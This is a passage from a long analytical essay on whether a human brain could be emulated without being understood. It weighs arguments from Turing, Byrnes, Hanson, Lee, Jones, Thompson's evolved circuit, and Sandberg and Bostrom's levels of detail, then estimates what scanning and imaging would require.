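The problems in the last two rows are probably the most serious. A photograph of the chip shows where the transistors are, and engineers already know what transistors do, but an image of a neuron leaves out much of what determines its response, such as which ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through its membrane) it has. Even a model that got every response right at the start would gradually come to behave differently from the original unless it also had the right rules for learning.

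The team also understood more than emulation is supposed to require. They knew how processors work in general, what this one's instructions did and which games it should run. They could have designed a simple processor themselves, so under the test for disputed cases, the 6502 is not an exception to the understanding claim. It shows that a copyist who knows the parts and has an accurate scan can do without the designer's plans, but not whether anyone can learn the parts of a brain well enough to copy it.

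### Can anyone work out a machine's insides from its behaviour?

Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" contains an argument that people have since used against brain modelling. Critics had said that humans could not be machines because nobody could find the laws governing their behaviour. Turing replied that observers might fail to find such laws even for a very simple machine. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a new number. He doubted that a thousand years would be long enough. Trying every possible number, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years.

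The later argument is that if no one can infer such a small program from its behaviour, no one will infer a model of the human brain from behaviour either. But emulation also relies on looking inside the brain. An engineer who read the Manchester computer's memory could have copied Turing's program without being able to predict any of its replies, just as the 6502 team copied a processor by examining its insides.

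Turing's argument does apply to proposals that skip the scan. One reply to Byrnes's 2023 post suggests filming and measuring a mouse from every side and training an artificial neural network to behave like it. This should work better on a mouse than on Turing's program, because animal behaviour has many regularities that a network can learn. But the network might not behave like the mouse in situations that the recordings don't cover, and the result would be a simulation.

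The same problem arises on a smaller scale, because researchers have to infer the rule f<sub>k</sub> for each type of neuron partly from how such cells respond to inputs. They are much better placed than Turing's challengers, since they can examine the inside of a cell and change one thing at a time. But they have to do this for hundreds of types, and a test lasting a few seconds may miss an effect that lasts eight hours.

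Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, make a broader case against "reverse engineering" the mind. They compare two historical successes. European potters reproduced Chinese porcelain in 1708, about four centuries after its invention. Engineers in the Soviet bloc cloned IBM's System/360 computers by 1971, six years after the originals went on the market. The porcelain had to match the original's physical properties, whereas the clones only had to run the same programs and could be quite different inside. Both groups used inside information, including from industrial espionage. A brain has no design plans to steal, and Guest and colleagues conclude that reverse engineering works only on things people have engineered.

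They set out the computer case formally. The task is to build a computer c that matches a target t, so that

c(P, i) = t(P, i)

for every program P and every input i to it. No general procedure can establish whether two computers meet this condition. Nor does a failed test necessarily tell the builders what to change.

Much of this argument does not apply to emulation. Guest and colleagues mainly criticise cognitive scientists who think that building a model is the way to explain the mind, and defenders of emulation agree that a copy need not explain anything. The formal task also assumes that the inside of the target is unknown, but a scan is meant to reveal it. Sandberg and Bostrom do not require perfect equivalence, only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Guest and colleagues also quote an engineer's judgement from 1985 that a microprocessor "probably cannot be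 reproduced from a specimen", but the 6502 team later reproduced a simple one that way.

The point about failed tests is much harder to answer. Suppose an emulated mouse brain has a seizure ten seconds after it starts. The cause might be a wrong rule for one type of cell, a chemical that nobody measured, or mistakes in the wiring. Builders who didn't understand how the brain works would have little idea where to look. The 6502 team avoided this problem because it traced the chip almost perfectly, with about one error in 2,500 components. At that rate, a map of a human brain would contain 68 billion wrong synapses. Brains do tolerate small faults better than processors do. In 44 per cent of Jonas and Kording's tests on the processor, the loss of a single transistor stopped every game. But no one knows how many errors, or what kinds, an emulation could tolerate.

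### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that copying a brain without understanding it depends on whether a connectome is enough. If it is, builders face the huge task of reproducing the brain's wiring, but they don't need to know how the brain works. But the usual connectome omits the electrical connections between neurons and the hormones and other chemicals that alter how neurons behave. Neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine can switch a whole circuit on or off or change its rhythm. In the worm *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing the wiring.

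This is a strong argument against any plan to upload a bare connectome. It is weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, who prefer levels of detail ranging from spiking networks, which leave out most of this chemistry, to models that include neuromodulation and neurotransmitter concentrations. Several people at their workshop already thought the simplest of these levels would be inadequate.

Mandelbaum replies that the smaller the important details are, the more builders will need to know and the more information they will have to collect, until copying is no longer a shortcut. If they had to copy the brain molecule by molecule, emulation would be out of reach for a very long time.

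That is a good reason to expect emulation to take longer and cost more. It is less relevant to the claim about understanding, because knowing how dopamine changes a cell's firing is still knowledge about parts. A team could measure this for every type of cell and still not know why the whole brain can do arithmetic. In practice, though, researchers often find out which chemical effects matter by studying what a circuit is for, so more detail probably means more understanding of function as well.

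Mandelbaum also raises the problem that, on one theory, conscious experience depends on the particular biology of brains, so a software copy would have none. Mandelbaum suggests that wanting something may require feeling something, in which case an emulation might have no desires and do nothing of its own accord. But if a model accurately reproduced the causes of a person's speech and movement, it would speak and move as that person would, whether or not it felt anything. An emulation that did nothing would have failed to copy the person's behaviour, and its builders could see that without a theory of consciousness, though the theory matters much more to someone who hopes to survive as an emulation.

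### Are the brain's learning principles easier to find?

The objections so far are that copying needs more knowledge than its supporters admit. Byrnes argues that a different kind of knowledge would be easier to get. Byrnes's earlier essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, distinguishes what a brain circuit achieves from how its cells achieve it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) For example, crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about thirty neurons that produces a rhythm. Researchers have known its wiring for decades and still cannot fully explain how the rhythm arises, but a programmer can write a rhythm in a single line of code.

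Byrnes thinks people could understand much of human intelligence well enough to program it. The neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, looks fairly uniform, and on this view it learns patterns, builds a model of the world and uses the model to choose actions. If a mechanism in it is useful, people should be able to understand what it contributes and write a program that does the same. Byrnes is less confident about the older regions that control instincts, where evolution may have kept a response just because it helped slightly more often than it hurt. If he is right, the principles of human intelligence may be easier to find than a complete account of a worm with a few hundred neurons.

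In the 2023 post, Byrnes applies the argument to emulation by imagining two programs. The first is a huge list of neurons, with the properties and connections of each. The second looks like ordinary machine-learning software, with readable algorithms and sensibly named variables, plus a huge table of numbers taken from one person's brain. Byrnes expects the second to be achievable and doubts that the first is.

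Byrnes suspects that the brain may have about as many peculiar kinds of low-level part as it has functional circuits to explain. The parts may therefore be no simpler to understand than the circuits, though one might expect them to be, since a few types of neuron could make up a great many different circuits. Byrnes estimates that the brain has at most a few thousand functional components, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body.

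The behaviour of the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin during breastfeeding is easier to describe than to explain. They fire together every few minutes while a baby suckles. Researchers needed another two decades after the key early experiments to explain how the neurons synchronise, partly because the cells communicate in unexpected ways. These researchers knew what result they were looking for, but a team blindly copying an entire brain would meet many such mechanisms without knowing what they were supposed to produce.

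Modern AI gives Byrnes's argument some support. Engineers know how to train large neural networks, but they struggle to explain what the networks have learned. In that case at least, the learning principles were much easier to find than the details of the result. But engineers chose those principles themselves, and their success doesn't show that anyone is close to finding the brain's. Byrnes calls the belief that people already vaguely understand the neocortex a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

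A trained network also supports the other side, because anyone with its file can copy it exactly without understanding it. This kind of copying is easy when a system stores what matters in a known, readable form, as the file does with the network's numbers. Brains may not store what matters that way, and Byrnes's examples are mostly reasons to think they don't.

If Byrnes is right, the understanding claim still holds. Builders would know the brain's learning principles before they had an emulation, and could use them to make brain-like AI without scanning anyone. Byrnes thinks emulations could be ahead of such AI by a couple of years at most. But the builders still couldn't read the table of numbers from a particular person, so they would be copying that person's memories without understanding them.

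Byrnes and the supporters of blind copying nevertheless both want to start by making a map of a human brain, with as much additional data as possible. Byrnes expects making this map to be the slow and expensive part.

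## Do evolved brains have details that a copy can leave out?

How hard that map is to make depends on how much physical detail it has to hold. A human brain contains roughly 10<sup>26</sup> atoms, and nobody proposes to record them all. Copying is practical only if a model can leave out most of this detail and still behave as the brain would. People disagree about whether evolved systems allow this.

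### When small details stop mattering

Scale separation is the condition that lets a modeller ignore detail. To put it more exactly, let x be the complete state of a system, down to its smallest parts, and let X = h(x) be a coarser description that throws most of x away. Many detailed states share the same X. The system has scale separation at that level if there is a rule F for which

X(t+1) ≈ F(X(t))

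whichever of those detailed states the system happens to be in. Bar-Yam's *Separation of scales* (2015) gives the example of a block sliding down a slope. Its molecules jostle constantly, but physicists average over them and predict the block's motion from a few quantities such as its weight and the friction.

Sandberg and Bostrom use a laser and a computer as examples of scale separation, where a model can leave out small-scale details and still predict large-scale behaviour. In a laser, vast numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but a model can predict how the different modes of the light grow and fade without following any atom. Similarly, a computer's logic depends only on whether each signal counts as a 0 or a 1. Turbulence, by contrast, has no scale separation. Swirls of every size affect one another, so there is no size below which a modeller can safely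 ignore them.

Nobody knows whether the brain has a cut-off below which a copy can leave out the details, or where it would be. Experimenters can sometimes change an animal's decision about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron. This suggests that a model made of larger units, such as groups of neurons, would miss things that matter, but it doesn't show that anything smaller than a neuron matters. Sandberg and Bostrom think a cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for the synapse's strength could replace the chemistry, or just above individual molecules, where a model could track concentrations instead. They accept that emulation would be infeasible if there were no cut-off.

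### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap divides the possibilities into eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. Each model from level 4 to level 10 includes everything in the model one level before it and adds more detail.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in early AI |
| 2. Brain regions | What each region does and how the regions connect |
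| 3. Populations of neurons | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins join together |
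| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes are inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Models further down the table require less understanding but more data and computing power. A molecular model needs an enormous number of simple facts, such as where each molecule is, while a model of brain regions needs a small number of very complicated ones.

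More detail doesn't always make a brain model better, even with unlimited computing power. Each added mechanism brings more parameters to measure, and *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (2024) points out that many combinations of parameters can produce similar activity. A detailed model may therefore match a recording even though its parameters are wrong. But according to Sandberg and Bostrom, the combinations that work tend to form isolated groups, so a small error in the parameters can still give a bad result.

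In an informal poll, most workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about less detailed models. Two others thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, though most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture an individual brain, but level 6 or a more detailed level was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals inside cells contribute.

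This evidence is weak because the roadmap thanks only thirteen participants by name, including Hanson, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are unlikely to think it hopeless. In later work, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the choice of necessary details a "central, unresolved question". They rate models on several scales, including wiring, cell types, learning and chemical signalling, because a model can be detailed in one respect and crude in another. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), which deals with preserving people for possible revival, reports many disagreements about how detailed a scan would have to be. Most people in that field respond by trying to preserve as much molecular structure as they can.

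Some results favour the simpler end of the range. A point neuron is a model cell with no internal geometry, so its voltage is the same everywhere. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (2019) reports that such models are excellent at reproducing the spikes that real neurons produce when experimenters inject a current. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a model of the mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of them biophysically detailed. When its builders replaced the detailed cells with point neurons, the results were consistent with the original model's. In effect, they compared level 5 with level 4 and found level 4 good enough for what they measured.

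But that test compared one model with another, and if both left out something important, their results could match and still be wrong. Injecting a current into a cell's body also bypasses most of its dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom note that dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways, so that parts of one neuron behave like a small network, and they doubt that a point neuron can capture this. A model that divides each cell into a few compartments may be enough for most of the computations that biologists have identified.

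### Does a copyist need a specification?

In 2011 Hanson discussed emulation on the podcast *EconTalk*, and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee replied that it would never work. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee argued that programmers can emulate a computer only because people designed it. Its designers specified which aspects of the machine matter and which an emulator may ignore. The brain has no such specification, so anyone modelling it has to guess what to leave out. He predicted that some guesses would be wrong and that the small errors would "snowball" as they do in a weather forecast.

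Lee is right that a specification makes the job much easier, but people can also discover by experiment that a detail doesn't matter, even in a system nobody designed. The block on the slope has no specification, yet the effects of its individual molecules still average out. One of Lee's readers added that emulators of old arcade machines also ignore a lot of real behaviour, such as what happens when the hardware overheats.

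Hanson's reply, *Signal Mappers Decouple*, gave a reason to expect scale separation in brains in particular. Evolution selected brains to turn certain inputs into useful outputs. Any device that does this has far more physical variables than signals. If the other variables leaked into the signals, the device would work badly, so a signal processor "simply must be designed to minimize the coupling" between the two. The weather was not selected to process signals, so nothing has insulated its large-scale behaviour from its small-scale details. Someone copying a brain would need to identify the signals in each type of cell and how the cell transforms them, but could ignore almost everything else.

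A critic complained that on this definition everything is a signal processor, even a rock. Hanson answered in *Functions /= Tautologies* that almost any object can hold something up, but a carpenter can still use a theory of support to work out what makes a good table leg. Likewise, viewing the brain as a signal processor implies that the details of a neuron matter if they alter the signals it passes on. This helps researchers choose experiments, but it doesn't predict how many such details there are, and Hanson admits that nobody knows.

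Hanson's main example was the artificial ear, or cochlear implant. A microphone picks up sound, a processor divides it into frequency bands, and a row of electrodes stimulates the hearing nerve at different places along the inner ear. At most about two dozen electrodes do the work of some 3,500 sensory cells. Users can often follow speech, though Hanson accepts that someone with one natural and one artificial ear could probably tell them apart.

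In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee objected that engineers had no need to scan an ear because they had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals. So the implant is not a case of copying, but most of the ear's physical detail still turned out to be unnecessary.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, raised a better objection: the implant works partly because the user's brain learns to interpret crude signals. An emulation would have imperfect parts throughout and no healthy brain to adapt to them. It might learn to compensate for some of its own errors, but its builders would first have to get its learning rules right.

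### An evolved circuit that used stray physics

Hanson's argument implies that an evolved signal processor should keep its signals separate from the rest of its physics. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an evolved circuit that did not keep them separate.

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured by software. The chip had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the signal, but Thompson provided none. He also allowed only a corner of the chip with 100 logic cells, each responding within a few billionths of a second. Many people thought the task impossible under those conditions.

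The computer began with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. It tried each one on the real chip, scored how differently the chip responded to the two tones, and produced a new generation by combining and mutating the better configurations. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit gave a steady five volts for one tone and zero for the other.

Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value to see which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, but fixing them still made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. They were probably influencing their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. The evolved circuit also used its cells as analogue components rather than logic gates, with voltages that no digital designer would have allowed.

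This disproves the strong form of Hanson's claim. Someone who read the 1,800 bits would have had the circuit's complete wiring diagram, but simulating it as ordinary digital logic would almost certainly have failed. The same approach worked for the 6502 processor because engineers had designed that chip to behave as digital logic.

But the circuit was fragile, which gives a reason to expect brains to be different. It worked perfectly only over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during evolution. It made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, and when he cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Moving the best configuration to another part of the same chip cut its score by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population did almost perfectly there, though, and 100 more generations restored full performance.

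Thompson proposed to prevent this by testing every configuration on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Natural selection tests brains in a similar way. Every animal grows a new brain from a new mixture of genes, and that brain has to cope with fever, hunger and age. A genetic design that relied on the accidental properties of one animal's tissue would not have lasted.

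Selection of this kind removes dependence on things that vary from one brain to another, but not on stray effects that are present in every brain. For example, if neighbouring nerve fibres always influence one another slightly through their electric fields, brains could evolve to rely on that influence, and a model containing only synapses would leave it out.

Neurons can affect their neighbors through the electric fields they produce. Biologists call these effects ephaptic, and some have claimed that they carry information in the hippocampus. Sandberg and Bostrom think they are mostly local, because insulation and the space between cells weaken them in most of the brain. If an emulation did need them, it would have to track the electric field in about 1.4 trillion small volumes. They estimate that this would take around ten terabytes of extra memory, which is manageable. Effects that nobody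 has noticed are the greater danger, because an identified effect may be fairly easy to add.

### Drugs and knocks on the head

Hanson also argued that people can do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug, even one that interferes with the chemicals neurons use to signal. If brains can tolerate that, emulations should tolerate the errors in a model. Hanson wants emulations as workers, so one that behaved like a mildly drugged person would be good enough.

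Brains keep working after moderate doses of drugs and knocks on the head, which is reasonable evidence that they don't depend on exact values everywhere. But a somewhat larger dose of an anaesthetic abolishes consciousness. Drugs therefore show that the brain is insulated from some chemical changes and extremely sensitive to others, and anyone copying a brain needs to know which are which. Tolerating a knock on the head also doesn't show that a model can omit a mechanism, because the knock leaves every mechanism in place.

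*BioSpaun* (2016) shows how the choice of detail limits what a model can be used for. Its builders put detailed neurons into parts of an existing brain model that could perform several tasks. They then simulated the effect of tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the channels through which sodium enters a neuron, and performance declined as the dose rose. They could not have simulated the poison in this way in simpler neurons without sodium channels. A laboratory that wanted to test drugs on an emulation would therefore need details that an employer could do without. Because people designed the model, its gradual decline is weak evidence of how a real brain would respond.

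### Protein folding since 2011

Lee's second post used proteins as its example instead of the weather. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists knew the sequences of many proteins and understood the chemistry well, but they still could not calculate the shapes efficiently. The general problem is thought to be NP-hard, which means that in the worst cases, the time every known method needs grows explosively with the length of the chain. Evolution does not select for brains that are easy to simulate, and Lee concluded that someone might know all about neurons and still be unable to compute what 100 billion of them would do.

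Hanson replied that proteins, like the weather, are not signal processors. Lee's readers found a more serious problem, which is that NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and nature doesn't solve those either. A cell folds a protein by letting physics take its course. Running an emulation is a similar task. If a model has N parts and a computer needs c operations to update each one, then T steps cost about

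N × T × c

operations. The total may be huge, but it grows in proportion to the size of the brain.

Lee had also doubted that even the most powerful computers would predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in an international test about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. These were natural proteins rather than arbitrary chains, and evolution had selected them partly because they fold reliably, but they were the kind biologists cared about.

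AlphaFold 2's success counts against Lee's pessimism, but it was not a success for copying. The system learned from a large collection of protein shapes that biologists had already measured, and it predicts a new shape almost directly, without following the protein as it folds. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, that makes it a simulation rather than an emulation. It was an engineered shortcut, as the priority claim would predict.

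The same approach might help emulation with a narrower problem. Zanichelli and colleagues want methods for inferring how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, because nobody can record from every cell in a large brain. A learning system could do this with enough examples that include measurements of both structure and behaviour, but such data from the same animal are extremely rare at present.

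### Is the molecule the basic unit?

The physicist Richard Jones made a more detailed case against emulation in Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded*. He compares the brain with the processor in a phone. No two processors are identical atom by atom, but engineers can predict what each will do because its components are simple and reliable and have clear thresholds. People designed that clean division between physics and logic. Jones sees no reason to expect one in a brain, where processing information physically rebuilds the connections that do the processing.

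Hanson answered in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that evolution also produces modular systems, such as organs, and that people already make chips that can be rewired as they run, such as field-programmable gate arrays, the kind of chip on which Thompson's circuit evolved. Engineers can emulate such a chip when it runs a conventional design, but Thompson's experiment shows that evolution can produce designs that don't keep the chip's layers separate.

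Jones next argues that the basic unit of information processing in living things is the molecule. Proteins change shape in response to their surroundings. They open channels, release neurotransmitters and alter the strength of synapses, and a single protein can act as a logic gate whose inputs are other molecules. Jones concludes that a true simulation would have to work at the molecular scale, which no foreseeable computer could do.

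Brains do work through proteins that change shape, but it doesn't follow that an emulation needs a molecular model. Muscles also work through such proteins, and Hanson points out that the same argument would require a molecular model of every muscle and bone. If thousands of similar molecules act together, a model may need only their concentration. For proteins, that would be level 7 rather than level 10.

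Jones's argument is most plausible for very small structures. The spines on which many synapses sit can contain so few molecules of a given kind that chance affects how their chemical reactions turn out. Sandberg and Bostrom report that chemical networks that can hold either of two stable states in a larger volume may lose that ability at this size. Concentrations then describe the chemistry poorly. A model might still work with the right probabilities, without tracking each molecule, but nobody has shown this for every process involved in memory.

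Jones also observes that synapses differ from one another and change over time, so the equations for each one need their own measured values. This objection is stronger because it would hold even if there were a cut-off at a convenient level. Hanson replies that most supporters of emulation already expect scans to record a good deal of chemistry as well as shape, which accepts the objection and makes it a problem for scanning.

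A scan of a dead brain also misses its electrical activity and the state of its molecules at the time, which Jones describes as the difference between a live brain and a lump of meat. The evidence on this point favours emulation, because people have recovered after nearly drowning in cold water even though their brain activity had stopped for a time. Whatever makes them who they are must have survived in the structure or chemistry of the tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation without the missing electrical and molecular information would probably have forgotten only the period just before the scan.

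### Chaos and the brain's own noise

Lee's remark about snowballing errors would still apply to a model at the right level. In a chaotic system, a small difference d<sub>0</sub> between two starting states grows roughly as

d(t) = d<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>λt</sup>

where λ measures how quickly the system amplifies differences. The time it takes to reach some noticeable size D is therefore

t = (1/λ) × ln(D/d<sub>0</sub>)

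The time a model can predict ahead grows only with the logarithm of its accuracy, so even a large gain in accuracy extends predictions only slightly. If, for illustration, differences in a brain doubled every tenth of a second, a model with errors a thousand times smaller would stay accurate for only about one second longer.

But the brain is noisy too. Synapses sometimes fail to release their chemicals, and molecules move at random. If somebody could start the same brain twice from exactly the same state, the noise would soon make the two runs diverge. An emulation whose errors are smaller than that noise would diverge from the original about as much as those two runs would diverge from each other. This is the reasoning behind Sandberg and Bostrom's softer test.

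Lee's own example, the weather, illustrates the difference. As one reader of the first post explained, forecasters run a weather model several times from slightly different starting points, and if it snows in three runs out of ten, they announce a 30 per cent chance of snow. The model can't predict whether it will snow on a particular day next month, but it can simulate a realistic climate. An employer or a friend would want an emulation to have the person's habits, skills and memories, which are like the climate. Jones's definition of uploading is stricter, because it requires accurate prediction of what the individual will do. If a second run of the original would fail that standard, no copy could meet it.

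Errors smaller than the brain's own noise can still matter if they all push in the same direction. If a faulty learning rule made a synapse 0.1 per cent weaker every day, the change would probably be far below the daily noise, but after a year the synapse would have lost about 31 per cent of its strength. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of about 2 per cent. A model's errors therefore need to be small compared with the noise and have no consistent direction, especially in processes whose effects accumulate, such as learning.

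Some people's doubt that a digital computer can imitate an analogue brain is easier to answer, because the computer's rounding errors can be smaller than the noise in recordings from brains. With M bits, the ratio of signal to rounding error is about 20 log<sub>10</sub>(2<sup>M</sup>) decibels, or roughly six more decibels for each extra bit. A neuron's voltage varies over about a tenth of a volt. Sixteen bits would divide that range into steps of 1.5 microvolts, while the background noise in electrical recordings from brains is tens of microvolts.

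The other worry is that the brain's noise is truly random, whereas a computer's random numbers are not. Jones traces this noise to quantum fluctuations and suggests, very tentatively, that it might make uploading impossible in principle. But a program that generates suitable random numbers should work just as well for reproducing behaviour, unless the noise contains a hidden pattern that the brain uses, and nobody has found one.

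### How to find the cut-off

Sandberg and Bostrom propose to test what a copy can leave out by building models of the same piece of nervous tissue at several levels of detail and comparing each with the real tissue. They suggest starting with the retina because researchers can reach it easily, understand it fairly well and control the light that enters it.

The noise criterion provides a pass mark. Let N be the typical difference between the tissue's responses when experimenters repeat the same stimulus, and let E<sub>L</sub> be the typical difference between those responses and the predictions of a model at level L. The cut-off for that tissue is the simplest level at which

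E<sub>L</sub> ≤ N

Researchers could then remove one detail at a time from a successful model to see which ones are necessary. Glial cells, which support neurons and also exchange signals with them, would be worth testing. Including them in full could multiply the storage an emulation needs by ten or more, though the computing needed would increase less because they act slowly. The growth of new neurons takes over a week, so a model run for only a few days could probably ignore it.

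A partial version of this experiment already exists. *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models* (2016) describes a procedure that turns a detailed model of a small piece of cortex into a network of point neurons, then compares the two on measures such as responses to sensory input and spontaneous activity. The full experiment would need living tissue in place of the detailed model.

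The test would also need to cover unusual conditions. A digital model of Thompson's circuit adjusted to give the right answers for two tones at 31°C might have passed a test at that temperature and failed at all others. Experimenters would have to silence cells, change the chemistry and wait for the tissue to learn, checking each time whether the model changed in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting data on wiring, molecules and activity from each individual animal, using worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, partly so that researchers can find out which details they need before paying for work on a mammal.

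A pass would be easier to interpret than a failure. If a level 4 model of the retina passed under all these conditions, level 4 would be enough for the retina, though perhaps not for the hippocampus. If it failed, the level might be too coarse, or the synapse measurements might be wrong. To test emulations of whole animals, Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to.

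## Which technologies does copying a brain need, and how far along are they?

Comparing an emulated snail with a real one requires a scan and a computer model made from it. Supporters of emulation think this technology could make the brain an exception to the rule, because people can measure its progress. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that emulation appeared to have a well-defined goal that people could reach by extending existing technology, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was. An engineer can measure how much tissue a microscope images in a day, work out how much faster it needs to be and look for ways to speed it up, but nobody could have used this approach to plan the discovery of how intelligence works.

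Measurable targets help people plan and raise money, but they can still be very distant, and having them did not put emulation ahead of AI. Companies built useful AI without knowing how far they had to go, while nobody has yet mapped the whole brain of a mouse.

### Who pays for the technology

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the technologies by who has a reason to develop them. Computers, data storage and simulated bodies and surroundings have large commercial markets, including video games. Microscopes, image analysis and models of neurons depend mainly on research budgets. A few technologies are fairly specific to emulation, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and working out a cell's properties from its picture. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this last group needed the most support and was the hardest to forecast, because so few people worked on it.

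Computers have become much faster since then, without any help from emulation. Japan's Earth Simulator performed 41 trillion operations a second in 2004, and El Capitan, an American supercomputer, now performs about 42,000 times as many. Tracing neurons through images has also progressed more than one might have expected. The roadmap treated automatically identifying connections as a problem specific to emulation, but it has benefited from general advances in machine learning, and Google Research now develops some of the best software for it.

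Research money goes to what researchers want to study, which may not include bigger brains. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the 2024 map of a fruit fly's brain. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock now wants to use the same kind of microscopy on smaller projects for biologists who lack the equipment, rather than take on another "Mount Everest". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

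### Preserving and imaging the tissue

A laboratory first pumps chemicals through the brain to fix its structure in place. For electron microscopy, technicians then stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes visible. Zanichelli and colleagues report reliable results with pieces about a millimetre thick, but larger brains are harder to cut cleanly into such pieces. Staining a whole brain evenly is also difficult. *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), the US National Institutes of Health's description of its grant to Harvard University, lists whole-brain staining among the advances still needed for a complete map of a mouse brain.

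The next step is to cut the tissue into extremely thin sections and photograph each one. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so the images have to be very fine. Suppose each image point covers 5 by 5 nanometres of a section 50 nanometres thick, which is 1,250 cubic nanometres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, or 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> cubic nanometres. The number of image points is therefore

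1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 1,250 ≈ 10<sup>21</sup>

At one byte per point, the images would fill a zettabyte, about a sixteenth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues report that compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. Storing the remaining eight exabytes would be expensive, but the largest data-centre companies could do it.

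Taking the pictures is a bigger problem. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and can sustain about 200 million points a second. One of them would need

10<sup>21</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>8</sup>) = 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> seconds

or roughly 160,000 years. To finish in ten years, a laboratory would need 16,000 of these machines, and only a handful of facilities in the world have more than one or two. A single advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million. A mouse brain is about 2,400 times smaller, so twenty machines could image one in around four years.

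Software may reduce these numbers greatly. *ZoomSEM* (2026) describes a neural network that turns coarse electron-microscope images into fine ones. When the microscope samples one point per 16-by-16 block, imaging is about 256 times faster, and cell-tracing programs do nearly as well on the restored images as on real fine ones. At that rate, the human brain would need about 600 machine-years. That figure leaves out overheads, which would take up a much larger share of the microscope's time at the faster scanning speed. The network also fills in detail partly from what it has learned about other tissue. *ZoomSEM* checks the results against real high-resolution images, but anyone copying an individual brain would want to know how often the network replaces an unusual synapse with a typical one.

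Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can be used instead of an electron microscope. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, which makes tiny structures large enough to see. With a version called LICONN, researchers traced neurons in mouse brain tissue using a standard microscope. They imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in six and a half hours. At that rate, a whole cubic millimetre would take about nine months. The microscope limits the speed, and faster optics already exist. According to HigherGov, a database of US government grants, one project is testing whether researchers can expand regions larger than a cubic millimetre, about ten times the current limit, and still reach this resolution.

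Expansion is attractive mainly because it provides chemical information. Electron microscopes produce grey images in which many different molecules look the same. In expanded tissue, technicians can attach coloured labels to particular proteins, including those that form the electrical connections missing from most connectomes.

These are the largest maps that Zanichelli and colleagues listed in 2025:

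| Tissue | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | About 300 | Complete, for about ten animals |
| Fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | About 166,000 | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | About 100,000 | Imaged and traced, with corrections under way |
| Mouse, 1 mm<sup>3</sup> of visual cortex | About 120,000 | About 2% of neurons fully corrected |
| Human, 1 mm<sup>3</sup> of temporal cortex | About 16,000 | 104 neurons fully corrected |

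The human sample is about 0.00007 per cent of a brain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* reports that five microscopes took almost six months to photograph the mouse sample's 26,500 sections. The whole project took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*.

### Tracing neurons and correcting the errors

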